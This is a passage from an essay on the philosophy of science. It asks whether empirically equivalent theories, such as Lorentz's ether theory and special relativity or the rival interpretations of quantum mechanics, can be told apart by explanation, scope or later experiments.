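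One way to do so is to send a light signal from A to B and back, and set B's clock on the assumption that the signal took equal times in each direction. If Lorentz is right, the signal actually took 10.001 milliseconds to reach B and 9.999 to return. B's clock is set as if the signal had taken 10 milliseconds to arrive, so it is one microsecond behind. The next signal from A also takes 10.001 milliseconds, but because B's clock is behind, the recorded time is 10. A signal from B to A takes 9.999 milliseconds, and the same error raises the recorded time to 10. In general, B's clock is behind by $vL/c^2$, which is exactly the amount needed to make the recorded times equal in both directions.

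The experimenters might instead set two clocks together at A and carry one to B at a low speed $u$. In Lorentz's theory, the travelling clock moves through the ether at $v + u$, and so runs a little slower than the one that stays. For small $u$, the extra loss per second is approximately $vu/c^2$. The journey lasts $L/u$ seconds, and the total loss is

$$\frac{vu}{c^2} \times \frac{L}{u} = \frac{vL}{c^2}$$

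This is again one microsecond. Carrying the clock more slowly doesn't help, because it loses time at a lower rate but for longer. Any other method has the same problem if its objects and signals obey Lorentz-invariant laws. Einstein stipulated in 1905 that light takes equal times in both directions, and used this to define when distant clocks agree. For Lorentz, the same procedure gives *local time*, which differs from the true time by an amount nobody can discover.

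### When the two theories became equivalent

These calculations use the finished version of Lorentz's theory. He reached it gradually, and he did not have it before Einstein's paper appeared. The centre of the theory is a change of variables. For motion along the $x$ direction it is

$$x' = \gamma(x - vt), \qquad t' = \gamma\left(t - \frac{vx}{c^2}\right)$$

with $y$ and $z$ unchanged. Lorentz proved that if some pattern of electric and magnetic fields in empty space satisfies Maxwell's equations as a function of $x$ and $t$, then suitably transformed fields with the same pattern in $x'$ and $t'$ satisfy them too. He called this the theorem of corresponding states. In modern terms, he had shown that Maxwell's equations for empty space have *Lorentz invariance*, meaning that they keep the same form under this transformation.

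Lorentz's mathematical theorem described only fields, so he needed a physical assumption to predict what happens to an instrument in motion. He supposed that a body that produces a certain field at rest rearranges itself in motion so that it produces the corresponding field. Contraction is one consequence. In most optical experiments, an observer looks at a pattern of light and dark, and places that are dark in one state are also dark in the corresponding state. The assumption therefore implied that such experiments would never reveal the earth's motion.

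It holds only if the laws of matter, including those governing whatever forces hold solids together, are also Lorentz invariant. In 1904 Lorentz had good reasons to believe this about optical instruments, but his theory did not yet agree with relativity everywhere. He still regarded $t'$ as a calculating device. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had interpreted it since about 1900 as the time that moving observers would read from clocks set by light signals, but Lorentz accepted this only after 1905, under Einstein's influence.

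Lorentz had also made a mistake about electric charge. His formula for the transformed charge density was $\rho' = \rho/\gamma$. Poincaré corrected it in 1905 to

$$\rho' = \gamma\rho\left(1 - \frac{v u_x}{c^2}\right)$$

where $u_x$ is the velocity of the charge along the $x$ direction. If the charge travels with the moving system, $u_x$ equals $v$ and the formulas agree. Otherwise they do not, so Lorentz had not established invariance for the full equations with moving charges. Poincaré also showed that two Lorentz transformations in succession amount to another transformation of the same family, which means that no frame stands out mathematically. And he repaired Lorentz's model of the electron, a ball of charge that would fly apart under its own repulsion, by adding a pressure that was not electromagnetic.

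The two theories also differed over energy. In relativity energy has inertia, so charging a condenser (a device that stores electric charge) increases its mass. In 1902 the physicist Frederick Trouton had looked for a small jolt when he charged a condenser moving with the earth. Lorentz calculated from his 1904 theory that a jolt would occur but be far too small for Trouton's apparatus to detect. Relativity predicts no jolt. Until Lorentz adopted the relativistic relations between energy, mass and momentum, the two theories were not empirically equivalent, and the underdetermination was temporary.

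Lorentz's theory became empirically equivalent to Einstein's once he assumed that *all* the laws governing matter are Lorentz invariant and that moving observers' instruments show the transformed coordinates $x'$ and $t'$. He could no longer hope to derive these assumptions from electromagnetism, because the electron needed something non-electromagnetic to hold it together. Lorentz maintained until his death in 1928 that the two theories made the same predictions and that choosing between them was a matter of taste.

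### Whether the ether is spare machinery

The philosopher John Norton suggested in 2008 that such pairs are often one theory in two formulations, one of which has *surplus structure*, meaning something the theory doesn't need to make its predictions. This is plausible for Newton's theory, since a physicist can delete absolute velocity and keep the rest. Norton thought the ether's state of rest was surplus in the same way.

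Bradley (2019), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, shows that removing the state of rest from Lorentz's theory does not produce Einstein's. Lorentz's theory has Newton's space and time plus a state of rest. Removing only the state of rest leaves *Galilean spacetime*, in which velocities are relative but all observers still share a single time. Maxwell's equations do not work in this spacetime because they fix the speed of light at $c$. If light moves at $c$ for one observer, the Galilean rule for adding velocities gives $c - v$ for another who follows the light at speed $v$ relative to the first. The equations can therefore hold for at most one of them, and without a state of rest, nothing in the theory determines which. Getting to Einstein's theory also requires giving up the single time. Bradley adds that the ether in Lorentz's theory helps explain why nobody can detect it,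 because moving bodies contract through their interaction with it.

There is a limit to how much this proves. From the transformation above,

$$c^2t'^2 - x'^2 = \gamma^2\left(1 - \frac{v^2}{c^2}\right)\left(c^2t^2 - x^2\right) = c^2t^2 - x^2$$

so a certain combination of time and distance is the same in every frame, although neither the time nor the distance is. In the finished theory, physicists can write every law using this combination alone. Bradley replies that this rewriting changes how one interprets the theory, and that seems right. Lorentz believed in the separate times and distances, and a formula that leaves them out describes a different world from his. The ether does no work in the predictions, but it does some in his explanation of them.

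Followers of Lorentz and Einstein therefore have a real disagreement about what exists, and no observation can settle it. But the case is hardly better than Newton's absolute velocity as a precedent for differences between predictors' *concepts*, because each side can do the other's calculations without learning anything new.

### Janssen's common-cause argument

Janssen (2002), in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, accepts that the theories are empirically equivalent but argues that Einstein's is better. Lorentz had to add the assumption that the laws of matter are Lorentz invariant, as the laws of electromagnetic fields are. Nothing in his theory connects these two facts. Newtonian space and time would lead one to expect laws of a different form, and each kind of force happens to depart from that form in the same way. In special relativity, all laws are Lorentz invariant because they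 all describe things in Minkowski spacetime.

When two students hand in essays with the same unusual errors, a teacher infers that they copied from a common source. Janssen relies on a similar principle, that one should infer a common cause for a striking set of coincidences whenever one is available. (He describes his principle only as akin to the usual one, since a spacetime is not an earlier event that produces later ones.)

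The list of coincidences has grown since Lorentz's time. A muon, a heavier relative of the electron, lives for an average of 2.2 microseconds at rest. In the 1970s, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, kept muons circulating in a ring at a speed for which $\gamma$ is about 29, and their average lifetime was about 64 microseconds. Muons decay through the weak nuclear force, which physicists discovered after Lorentz had completed his theory. He would have to accept as another coincidence that these decays slow down in moving matter by exactly the same factor as electromagnetic processes.

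Bradley describes another of Janssen's examples, which Einstein had also used. Moving a magnet past a wire produces a current in the wire, and moving the wire past the magnet produces the same current. For Lorentz these are different processes, because a magnet moving through the ether creates an electric field, while a magnetic force acts on a wire moving through it. Special relativity treats them as one process seen by two observers.

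Other explanations of Einstein's advantage are weaker. The philosopher Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that Einstein's approach was more fruitful because it led to general relativity, which explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. But *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for the electrodynamics of moving bodies* points out that Lorentz also knew how to exploit Lorentz invariance. In 1895 he used an early form of the transformation to derive how much moving water drags light along, and in 1899 he obtained the generalisation of Newton's second law that Max Planck published in 1906. Janssen attributes the difference to the theories' claims about space and time.

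He also thinks Lorentz had a better reason for keeping the ether than most people allow. A field is a pattern of properties, and Lorentz thought something must have those properties. Some modern philosophers say the points of spacetime have them. The argument is respectable, but it supports only the existence of something that has the properties, and that thing need not have a state of rest. Einstein made the same point in a 1920 lecture at Leiden, where he was willing to call the spacetime of general relativity an ether as long as nobody ascribed motion to it.

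### The reply that matter explains spacetime

Janssen explains the behaviour of matter by the structure of spacetime. The physicist John Bell and the philosopher Harvey Brown prefer to start with the behaviour of matter and use it to explain the structure of spacetime.

In a 1976 essay on teaching relativity, Bell imagined gently accelerating the heavy nucleus of an atom with one orbiting electron. Working in a single frame, he calculated the electron's motion from Maxwell's equations and the relativistic law for its momentum. The orbit flattens along the direction of motion by the factor $\gamma$, and each circuit takes longer by the same factor. A student can therefore derive contraction and slowing from forces, as Lorentz had wanted to, without first giving up familiar ideas about time. Bell recommended this as a way of teaching and did not claim that it proved an ether exists. To extend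 the result from this atom to every clock and rod, one must still assume that all the laws involved are Lorentz invariant.

Brown developed a general view along these lines in *Physical Relativity* (2005). He rejects both the ether and a preferred frame. He holds that Minkowski's geometry summarizes how rods, clocks and light behave, and that they behave this way because of the laws that govern them. He challenges Janssen to explain how the geometry could make matter behave this way. Suppose that some new kind of matter had laws that were not Lorentz invariant. A rod made from it would not contract by the right factor, and the Minkowski spacetime around it would not make it do so. The geometry describes the rod correctly only if the rod's laws are Lorentz invariant. Martínez, writing about Brown's book, agrees that one need not follow Einstein in thinking that the geometry of special relativity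 acts on bodies.

This is a good objection to treating spacetime as a kind of force. Janssen can answer that he never needed such a force, since a claim about spacetime limits in advance which laws are possible. Brown leaves it unexplained that all the laws share one symmetry, which is the coincidence Janssen complained of in Lorentz's theory. But unlike Lorentz, Brown does not also assert a Newtonian background that would lead one to expect a different symmetry. Bradley observes that Einstein's theory is preferable to Lorentz's whether Janssen or Brown is right. If spacetime explains the laws, only the Minkowski spacetime of Einstein's theory has the right structure to do so. If the laws explain spacetime, they also lead to Minkowski spacetime and give no support to Lorentz's Newtonian time.

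A defender of the ether could still look for a physical common cause. Shanahan (2014), in *A Case for Lorentzian Relativity*, proposes that matter and radiation change alike because both consist of waves that travel at the speed of light. He models a particle at rest as a standing wave, made of waves moving inwards and outwards with frequency $\omega_0$. In a moving particle, the waves directed forwards and backwards have frequencies

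$$\omega_1 = \gamma\omega_0\left(1 + \frac{v}{c}\right), \qquad \omega_2 = \gamma\omega_0\left(1 - \frac{v}{c}\right)$$

Adding them produces a pattern that travels at $v$, is shorter by the factor $\gamma$, and contains the term $t - vx/c^2$, which is the shift in local time. If all matter worked like this, Lorentz's coincidence would disappear. But the factor $\gamma$ is already present in the frequencies at this stage, and Shanahan acknowledges that the model is unphysical at its centre, where the wave becomes infinite. The model illustrates the kind of theory that would answer Janssen, but it falls far short of accounting for all the known forces.

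### Can explanation break the tie?

Even if Einstein's theory explains more, that may not make it more likely to be true. Van Fraassen could accept everything Janssen says and reply that explanatory power is a practical advantage but no reason for belief. Lorentz's remark about taste expresses a similar attitude, although he was not neutral. Shanahan quotes Lorentz's complaint that "Einstein simply postulates what we have deduced, with some difficulty".

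Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, agrees that virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power cannot settle the choice in a fully objective way, but he argues that evidence can, even though the theories make the same predictions. He draws on Laudan and Leplin, who held that a theory can gain support from evidence it does not itself predict. Evidence about one hypothesis can support a broader theory, which can then support a second hypothesis that made no prediction about that evidence. Two rivals with the same predictions may therefore receive different support if only one of them belongs to a successful broader theory. The obvious candidate for that broader theory is general relativity, which has a great deal of evidence of its own and reduces over small regions to special relativity, with no ether. Acuña and Dieks conclude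 from the same case that empirical equivalence is an ordinary scientific problem, which scientists deal with as their knowledge grows, and that it needs no solution from epistemology.

This moves the problem to a larger theory, though it is attractive as a description of what physicists do. If someone found an ether version of general relativity with all the same predictions, the same question would arise about those two theories. The extra support also depends on the rest of physics. If physicists came to accept Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation of quantum mechanics that usually relies on a preferred frame, Lorentz's followers would have a broader theory of their own.

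Janssen's argument seems the strongest of these, and it rests on probability more than taste. It would be surprising if many unrelated laws all happened to hide a state of rest, but it is unsurprising that they look that way if there is no such state. This won't persuade someone who rejects all inference from coincidence to explanation, but that person would also have to reject the inference about the students' essays.

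### What modern tests exclude

Physicists have kept repeating the Michelson-Morley experiment with better equipment. In 2015 Moritz Nagel and colleagues compared the frequencies of two rotating sapphire resonators, cooled to very low temperatures, and found that the speed of light did not depend on direction down to about one part in $10^{18}$. That limit is roughly a hundred million times finer than the one from 1887. In 2024 the LHAASO collaboration, which runs an observatory in Sichuan, used a gamma-ray burst from October 2022 to test whether light of very high energy travels at a slightly different speed. If any difference grows in proportion to energy, it is less than about one part in $10^{17}$ for photons of a trillion electronvolts.

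Results like these exclude ether theories in which the compensation is imperfect, for instance because some kind of matter contracts by the wrong amount. They cannot exclude Lorentz's finished theory, which predicts a null result at any precision. A positive result would refute both Lorentz's theory and special relativity, since both imply that all laws are Lorentz invariant. Lorentz's followers might accept such a result more easily, because they could drop the assumption of universal invariance and keep the ether, which would then be detectable.

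The ether interpretation is harder to defend once gravity is included. In general relativity, matter curves spacetime, and Minkowski's flat geometry holds only approximately in small regions. A follower of Lorentz can try to add a preferred way of slicing the curved spacetime into successive moments and call it true time. In models of the expanding universe, a natural candidate is the frame in which the radiation left over from the early universe looks nearly the same in all directions. The solar system moves at about 370 km/s relative to this frame. But astronomers detect that motion by observing the radiation, and the laws of physics do not single the frame out, so calling it the ether's frame is an extra assumption. Some solutions of Einstein's equations cannot be sliced into successive moments. Kurt Gödel found one in 1949, a rotating universe, which the ether theorist has to declare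 impossible.

Another approach treats gravity as a field on a flat background, with the field affecting every rod and clock equally. Richard Feynman and others recovered Einstein's equations this way. The background geometry is then undetectable, much like Lorentz's ether, although the method does not obviously cover spacetimes whose overall shape is not that of flat space. The ether reading therefore extends to a good part of general relativity, but probably not to all of it, and extending it requires more coincidences. In 2017 detectors picked up gravitational waves and gamma rays from the merger of two neutron stars about 130 million light years away. The two signals arrived within two seconds of each other, so their speeds agree to within a few parts in $10^{15}$. On Lorentz's account, this agreement between the speeds of gravity and light would be another coincidence.

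## Interpretations of quantum mechanics

Most physicists eventually sided with Einstein against Lorentz, but they have never reached a comparable agreement about quantum mechanics. They have shared its mathematics since von Neumann's 1932 book, and they all calculate probabilities from $|\psi|^2$, but they disagree about what the wave function $\psi$ describes and whether anything exists besides it.

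### One electron and two slits

Suppose that a source sends electrons one at a time towards a barrier with two narrow slits, and that a screen behind the barrier flashes wherever an electron lands. Each electron produces one small flash. After many thousands of electrons, the flashes form bright and dark bands. Write $\psi_1$ for the part of the wave function that comes through the upper slit and $\psi_2$ for the part that comes through the lower one. The probability of a flash at a given point is proportional to

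$$|\psi_1 + \psi_2|^2 = |\psi_1|^2 + |\psi_2|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Re}(\psi_1^*\psi_2)$$

The last term produces the bands. The total is four times what one slit would give where the two parts are equal, and zero where they are equal and opposite, although electrons do reach those places if the experimenter closes one slit. If the experimenter puts a detector at the slits to see which one each electron uses, the bands disappear.

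Between source and screen, the wave function obeys Schrödinger's equation:

$$i\hbar\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial t} = -\frac{\hbar^2}{2m}\nabla^2\psi + V\psi$$

where $V$ is the potential energy. The trouble starts when one applies the same equation to the screen. Let $\Phi_0$ be the wave function of the dark screen, and $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ those of a screen that has flashed at A or at B. The equation is linear, so an electron whose wave function covers both places gives

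$$(a\,\psi_A + b\,\psi_B)\,\Phi_0 \;\longrightarrow\; a\,\psi_A\Phi_A + b\,\psi_B\Phi_B$$

The result contains both flashes, but the experimenter sees only one. This is the *measurement problem*. Textbooks say that a measurement makes the wave function *collapse* to one term, with probability $|a|^2$ or $|b|^2$, but they don't say which physical processes count as measurements.

*Bohmian mechanics*, which Louis de Broglie sketched in 1927 and David Bohm developed in 1952, adds particles to the wave function. *On Bohmian Mechanics, Particle Creation, and Relativistic Space-Time* (Tumulka, 2018) describes the theory's electrons as "point particles in the literal sense". In the double-slit experiment, each electron goes through one slit, while the wave goes through both and steers the electron away from the dark bands. Both terms of the wave function remain at the screen, but the screen's particles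 are in the arrangement described by only one of them.

Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the wave function never collapses and needs no additions. On this *many-worlds* view, the electron goes through both slits, and the experimenter sees a flash at A in one branch of the wave function and a flash at B in another. Once two branches differ in the positions of vast numbers of particles, they practically never interfere again. This loss of interference, called *decoherence*, is why neither experimenter notices the other. Critics ask what a probability of one quarter could mean if every outcome occurs.

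People who agree that the wave function is real still disagree about what kind of thing it is. Guo's *Next Best Thing* discusses *wavefunction realism*, the view that the wave function is a physical field in a space with three dimensions for every particle. On this view, two electrons need six dimensions, and the familiar three emerge from how things interact. Other realists keep ordinary space and accept that a region can have properties that its parts do not determine.

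Collapse theories change Schrödinger's equation so that collapse happens without any measurement. The best known is GRW, which Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986. A single electron's wave function almost never collapses in flight, so it passes through both slits. The screen contains so many particles that one of the two terms in the wave function disappears almost at once.

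Others think that the wave function represents information or belief. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that Anton Zeilinger told a centenary meeting in 2025 that "there is no quantum world". *QBists* think a wave function expresses one person's expectations about their own future experiences, and that collapse is a change in those expectations. In Carlo Rovelli's *relational* view, quantum states describe only how systems relate to one another. According to the older Copenhagen interpretation, which combines ideas of Bohr and Heisenberg, an unobserved electron has no definite position. Its followers often consider it meaningless to ask which slit the electron went through.

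### Why Bohmian particles give the standard statistics

Schrödinger's equation determines how $|\psi|^2$ changes. Multiply the equation by $\psi^*$ and subtract the complex conjugate of the result. The potential is real, so it drops out, leaving

$$\frac{\partial |\psi|^2}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot\mathbf{j}, \qquad \mathbf{j} = \frac{\hbar}{m}\,\mathrm{Im}(\psi^*\nabla\psi)$$

This *continuity equation* implies that the probability inside a region changes only by flowing across its boundary, and $\mathbf{j}$ is the flow. Bohm's *guidance equation* makes the particle move with it:

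$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \mathbf{v} = \frac{\mathbf{j}}{|\psi|^2} = \frac{\hbar}{m}\,\mathrm{Im}\left(\frac{\nabla\psi}{\psi}\right)$$

For a simple travelling wave $e^{ikx}$, the velocity is $\hbar k/m$, which is the usual momentum divided by the mass.

Now imagine running the experiment many times, with the particles' starting positions spread out with density $\rho$. Particles do not vanish or appear on the way, so their density obeys

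$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(\rho\mathbf{v})$$

Whenever $\rho$ equals $|\psi|^2$, $\rho\mathbf{v}$ equals $\mathbf{j}$, and the two densities change at the same rate everywhere. So if they are equal at the start, they stay equal. Bohmians call this property *equivariance*. Because of it, the electrons form bright and dark bands at the screen, although each one follows a single path.

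If the slits are identical, the wave function above the midline mirrors the one below. Its slope across the midline is therefore zero at the midline, and so is a particle's velocity in that direction. Since no particle's path crosses the midline, an electron that lands in the upper half of the screen must have come through the upper slit, even though the pattern it helps to form depends on both slits being open.

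The same argument applies to the electron and all the particles of the screen together. John Bell pointed out that it covers any experiment whose result is recorded as the position of something, such as a pointer or a mark on paper. But in a system of many particles, each particle's velocity can depend on where all the others are at that instant, so the theory usually needs a preferred reference frame.

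Bohmian mechanics could also depart from standard statistics if the particles' starting positions did not follow $|\psi|^2$. Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì argued in 1992 that one should expect the $|\psi|^2$ distribution in a typical Bohmian universe. Given that distribution, Bohm's and Everett's theories agree about every measurement of slow particles whose number stays fixed, because both use Schrödinger's equation unchanged.

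Bohm's approach also leaves the particles' law of motion ambiguous. Equivariance uses only the divergence of $\mathbf{j}$, so one can add any flow $\mathbf{k}$ with zero divergence and let particles move with velocity $(\mathbf{j}+\mathbf{k})/|\psi|^2$, which changes their paths without changing the density. The infinitely many laws of this kind resemble the versions of Newton's theory with different absolute velocities. They all contain the same particles and wave but differ over motions that the measured densities do not reveal.

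### The tunnelling experiment of 2025

In July 2025, Sharoglazova, Puplauskis and colleagues reported an experiment that seemed to contradict the guidance equation, in *Energy–speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics*. It concerned an old worry that the Bohmian particle stands still when $\psi$ is real, as in the lowest state of the harmonic oscillator, because $\nabla\psi/\psi$ then has no imaginary part. *On a Common Misconception Regarding the de Broglie–Bohm Theory* notes that Einstein discussed a similar case, a particle in a box, in 1953.

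Something similar happens at a potential step, a sudden rise in potential energy. A classical particle with too little energy turns back at the foot of the step. A quantum wave function extends into the step, shrinking exponentially. In a steady state, one can choose the wave function there to be real-valued, so the particle's velocity in Bohmian mechanics is zero.

The experimenters used light trapped between two mirrors. Photons in such a cavity move sideways like particles with a mass of about $7 \times 10^{-36}$ kg. Tiny reliefs on one mirror guided them along a channel to a step, where a second channel opened beside the first. Light passes between the channels at a known rate $J_0$, which served as a clock. If all the light starts in the main channel, the fraction in the other one after a short time $t$ is $(J_0t)^2$. Replacing $t$ by $x/v$ gives

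$$\text{fraction in second channel} \approx \left(\frac{J_0 x}{v}\right)^2$$

so the growth of this fraction with distance $x$ yields a speed $v$.

For light with enough energy to climb the step, this speed matched the Bohmian velocity. For light without enough energy, the data fitted $v = \sqrt{2|\Delta|/m}$, where $\Delta$ is the kinetic energy inside the step and is negative. When $\Delta$ is −0.09 millielectronvolts, the formula gives about 2,000 km/s. The group also measured the phase of the light and used the guidance equation to calculate an average Bohmian velocity of 59 ± 42 km/s, which is consistent with zero.

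Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025), in *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics*, published a reply whose abstract reads, in full, "No, it does not." What the cameras recorded was the distribution of light between the channels. This is $|\psi|^2$, and Bohmian mechanics gets it right by equivariance. They estimated that light leaking through the mirrors produces a small Bohmian velocity of about 30 km/s, and argued that the much larger figure is not the speed of anything. Inside the step, the light is a sum of two patterns, one symmetric between the channels and one antisymmetric, which fade at different rates $\kappa_+$ and $\kappa_-$. As one fades faster, what remains is shared more evenly. The fraction in the second channel therefore grows with distance even in a steady state with no flow along it, and the fit returns

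$$v = \frac{2J_0}{|\kappa_- - \kappa_+|}$$

which is a comparison of decay rates. *The measured speed in the evanescent regime reflects the spatial decay* (2025) has the same diagnosis in its title.

*Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region* (Beck, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses only Schrödinger's equation to explain why the clock works above the step but fails below it. Above the step, one can cut the wave into short packets that travel along the channels without overlapping. Each packet swaps between channels at the rate $J_0$, so distance travelled measures time. Below the step, there are no such packets, and the position along the channel and the exchange between channels are too entangled for $J_0$ to set the rate of exchange. If this is right, the inference to a speed fails in standard quantum mechanics as well. Beck and colleagues also found that a supporting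 calculation of how long photons stay inside the step had averaged over photons that never entered it. Their corrected calculation agrees with the Bohmian dwell time.

The experimenters, Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis (2025), maintain their position in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics*. They concede that Bohmian mechanics reproduces the measured densities, but say they are challenging the guidance equation as a law of motion. In a revised version, they reply to Beck and colleagues that their own method uses only the initial growth of the fraction, which has the same quadratic form above and below the step. They also construct another theory with particle paths, in which equal numbers of particles inside the step move right and left at speed $v$, so the net flow is zero. The density in this theory is the standard one.

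This last construction seems to count against the experimenters. It has particles moving at thousands of kilometres a second where Bohm's theory has them almost at rest, yet it fits the same stationary density. The experimenters can argue that their notion of speed is more natural, but the density alone cannot establish that. Beck and colleagues have the stronger argument about whether the result conflicts with Bohmian mechanics. The dispute illustrates how little the statistics constrain the particles' paths.

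### Collapse theories make different predictions

GRW is not a true equivalent of the other theories. It says that each particle's wave function undergoes a sudden localisation at random times, on average once in $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. The localisation multiplies the wave function by a bell curve about $10^{-7}$ metres wide:

$$\psi(\mathbf{x}) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{N}\, e^{-|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}|^2/2r^2}\,\psi(\mathbf{x}), \qquad r \approx 10^{-7}\ \text{m}$$

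where $N$ restores the total probability to one. The centre $\mathbf{c}$ is random, and is more likely to fall where $|\psi|^2$ is large.

An electron crossing a laboratory will almost certainly not undergo a localisation, but in a pointer containing $10^{23}$ particles, some particle undergoes one about ten million times a second. Suppose the pointer's wave function is a sum of two terms, and the pointer's positions in the two terms are a centimetre apart. If the bell curve is centred on one particle's position in the first term, it is practically zero at that particle's position in the second, so multiplying by it removes the whole second term. Because $|\psi|^2$ determines the probability of each centre, each term survives with its standard probability, $|a|^2$ or $|b|^2$.

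The theory therefore predicts that interference will fail for large enough objects. Physicists in Vienna have produced interference with clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms, which contain about 170,000 protons and neutrons. At GRW's original rate, such a cluster would undergo a localisation about once every 2,000 years, but it crosses the apparatus in a small fraction of a second. These experiments rule out much higher collapse rates but are far from sensitive enough to test the original one.

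Indirect tests reach further than direct ones. Collapse theories predict that collapses jostle particles, so matter should warm very slightly and jostled charges should emit X-rays. In 2025 the XENONnT collaboration, which runs an underground xenon detector in Italy to look for dark matter, searched for this radiation and reported the first experimental exclusion of the original parameter values of *continuous spontaneous localization* (CSL), a successor to GRW in which collapse is gradual. The limit assumes that the random disturbance causing collapse is equally strong at all frequencies. If the disturbance were weaker at high frequencies, matter would emit fewer X-rays. The limit also does not apply directly to GRW, which has a different collapse law. But the result is a good example of how temporary underdetermination can end for one version of a theory when later researchers make an observation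 that the theory's inventors could not.

### Wallace's argument from quantum field theory

Philosophers often cite the Everett, Bohm and collapse interpretations as the best real case of underdetermination in science. Wallace (2022), in *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined*, disagrees because Bohmian and collapse theories account for only a tiny part of the evidence for quantum mechanics. Their well-developed versions cover a fixed number of slow particles, but most of the evidence involves *quantum field theory*, which also covers light and the creation and destruction of particles.

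Bohm's theory of particles and GRW do not include the quantum theory of light, so they can't be used to calculate exactly how blue the sky is, which depends on air molecules scattering blue light more than red. The two-slit experiment raises the same problem. Bohm's theory can follow the electron to the screen, but the flash it produces there is a burst of photons, which the theory doesn't cover. Its defenders can't dismiss the flash as a detail of the equipment, because their account of measurement requires following the process until the result appears in the positions of large objects. Wallace reviews lists of standard experiments and finds only a few that the two theories can probably describe from start to finish. One is the original Stern-Gerlach experiment, in which silver atoms piled up on a plate until people could see them.

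The theories are difficult to extend mainly because of what the added variables have to do, rather than because of equivariance. The quantity a Bohmian chooses to have definite values must appear exactly in the basic laws and also determine where pointers are. Particle position meets both requirements in the simple theory. In quantum field theory, however, particles are approximate, and the right description depends on the energy. Physicists use protons and neutrons at low energies but quarks and gluons at high ones. Even an electron's mass, which appears in the guidance equation, depends on the energy scale. Using the measured mass makes the law inexact, while using the underlying value means the particles no longer follow the $|\psi|^2$ of the low-energy theory. Ward Struyve and Hans Westman gave definite values to fields instead, but Wallace sees no reason to expect that the underlying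 field values would track ordinary light once interactions are included.

In reply, the Bohmian Jean Bricmont claims that existing Bohmian models already give all the predictions of the usual field theories. Wallace challenges Bohmians to calculate one prediction, such as how often electrons and positrons scatter at a given angle, with the first quantum corrections, and to follow it through to a visible record. He says that nobody has done this for any prediction. Dürr and Dustin Lazarovici reply that no mathematically sound relativistic theory with interactions exists yet, so Bohmians have no finished theory to match. Wallace regards this as fifty years out of date, because physicists now treat field theories as reliable accounts of large scales that leave out very small ones. This is a good defence of the predictions, but it is less persuasive against someone who wants exact laws about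 what exists, and who may reasonably doubt that a theory limited to large scales can provide them. Tumulka describes continuing work on Bohmian theories with particle creation and relativistic spacetime.

The philosophers Craig Callender and Matthias Egg treat wider scope as one merit to be weighed against others, such as the clarity of Bohm's picture. Wallace replies, convincingly, that merits like clarity should only decide between theories that make the same predictions, so they can't make up for a theory's failure to predict the data. Newton's gravity is simpler than general relativity and agrees with it for slow bodies in weak fields, yet nobody says that the choice between them is open given the evidence.

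Still, Bohmian mechanics makes no prediction about the colour of the sky, rather than a wrong one, and a later version might make the right one. Wallace has shown that the current theories are not empirically equivalent across physics, and his argument does not require equivalence to be impossible. Anyone who cites quantum mechanics as a case of permanent underdetermination is therefore relying either on a restricted domain or on a theory that nobody has yet written.

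### What physicists believe

In 2025 *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and also invited people attending the centenary meeting. More than 1,100 replied, or roughly 7 percent. Scientific American, which reprinted the results, gives these shares for the interpretation that respondents favoured:

| Interpretation | Share |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
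| Information-based ("epistemic") | 17% |
| Many worlds | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
| Relational | 4% |

Only 24 percent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. Others called it adequate, or useful in some circumstances. When asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 31 percent said yes, 14 percent said no, and 48 percent said the question was meaningless.

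MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) had already described similar divisions among 33 participants at a 2011 conference. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) found a range of views at every career stage in *Nature*'s data.

The response rate was so low that the exact shares may not represent physicists in general. Many respondents also seem not to have thought the matter through. Of those who chose Copenhagen, 29 percent said that the wave function is real, which is hard to reconcile with the usual version of that view. Only 20 percent of people who had done research on the foundations of quantum mechanics chose Copenhagen. So the disagreement is poor evidence that the interpretations are equally good. It also doesn't establish that no observation could decide between them, and 58 percent of respondents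 expected experiments to help. Complete agreement would not have settled the matter either, since physicists could all have learned the same interpretation from the same textbooks.

The survey is better evidence about the people who make predictions. Their success with the same theory has not led them to agree about what exists, and many of them predict well without a firm belief about it. As in the dispute over the ether, though, people with different beliefs do the same calculations. A Bohmian and an Everettian both predict the bands on the screen by squaring the size of $\psi_1 + \psi_2$.

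## When two theories count as one theory in different words

Followers of Lorentz disagree with followers of Einstein about whether there is an ether, and Bohmians disagree with Everettians about whether electrons have definite positions. The argument from precedent needs pairs of theories that differ about what exists. Two versions of one theory in different words do not support it, so it matters how many of the known pairs are real rivals.

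### Norton's dilemma

*Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton 2003) gives a general reason to doubt the usual examples of distinct theories that make the same predictions. To prove that two theories have the same observable consequences, we need a manageable description of those consequences. That description will almost certainly use each theory's central terms, because a theory whose predictions could be described without those terms would not need them. The proof must therefore connect the central terms of one theory with those of the other. A proof short enough for a philosophy paper can probably do this only if the theories have similar structures.

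Suppose someone finds such a proof. If one can convert each theory into the other without loss, they may well be notational variants. If something in one theory has no counterpart in the other, the predictions don't depend on it, and it is probably surplus. For example, the proof that nobody can detect absolute velocity in Newton's theory works because the added term $wt$ cancels out of every force. That cancellation is also a reason to think absolute velocity is surplus.

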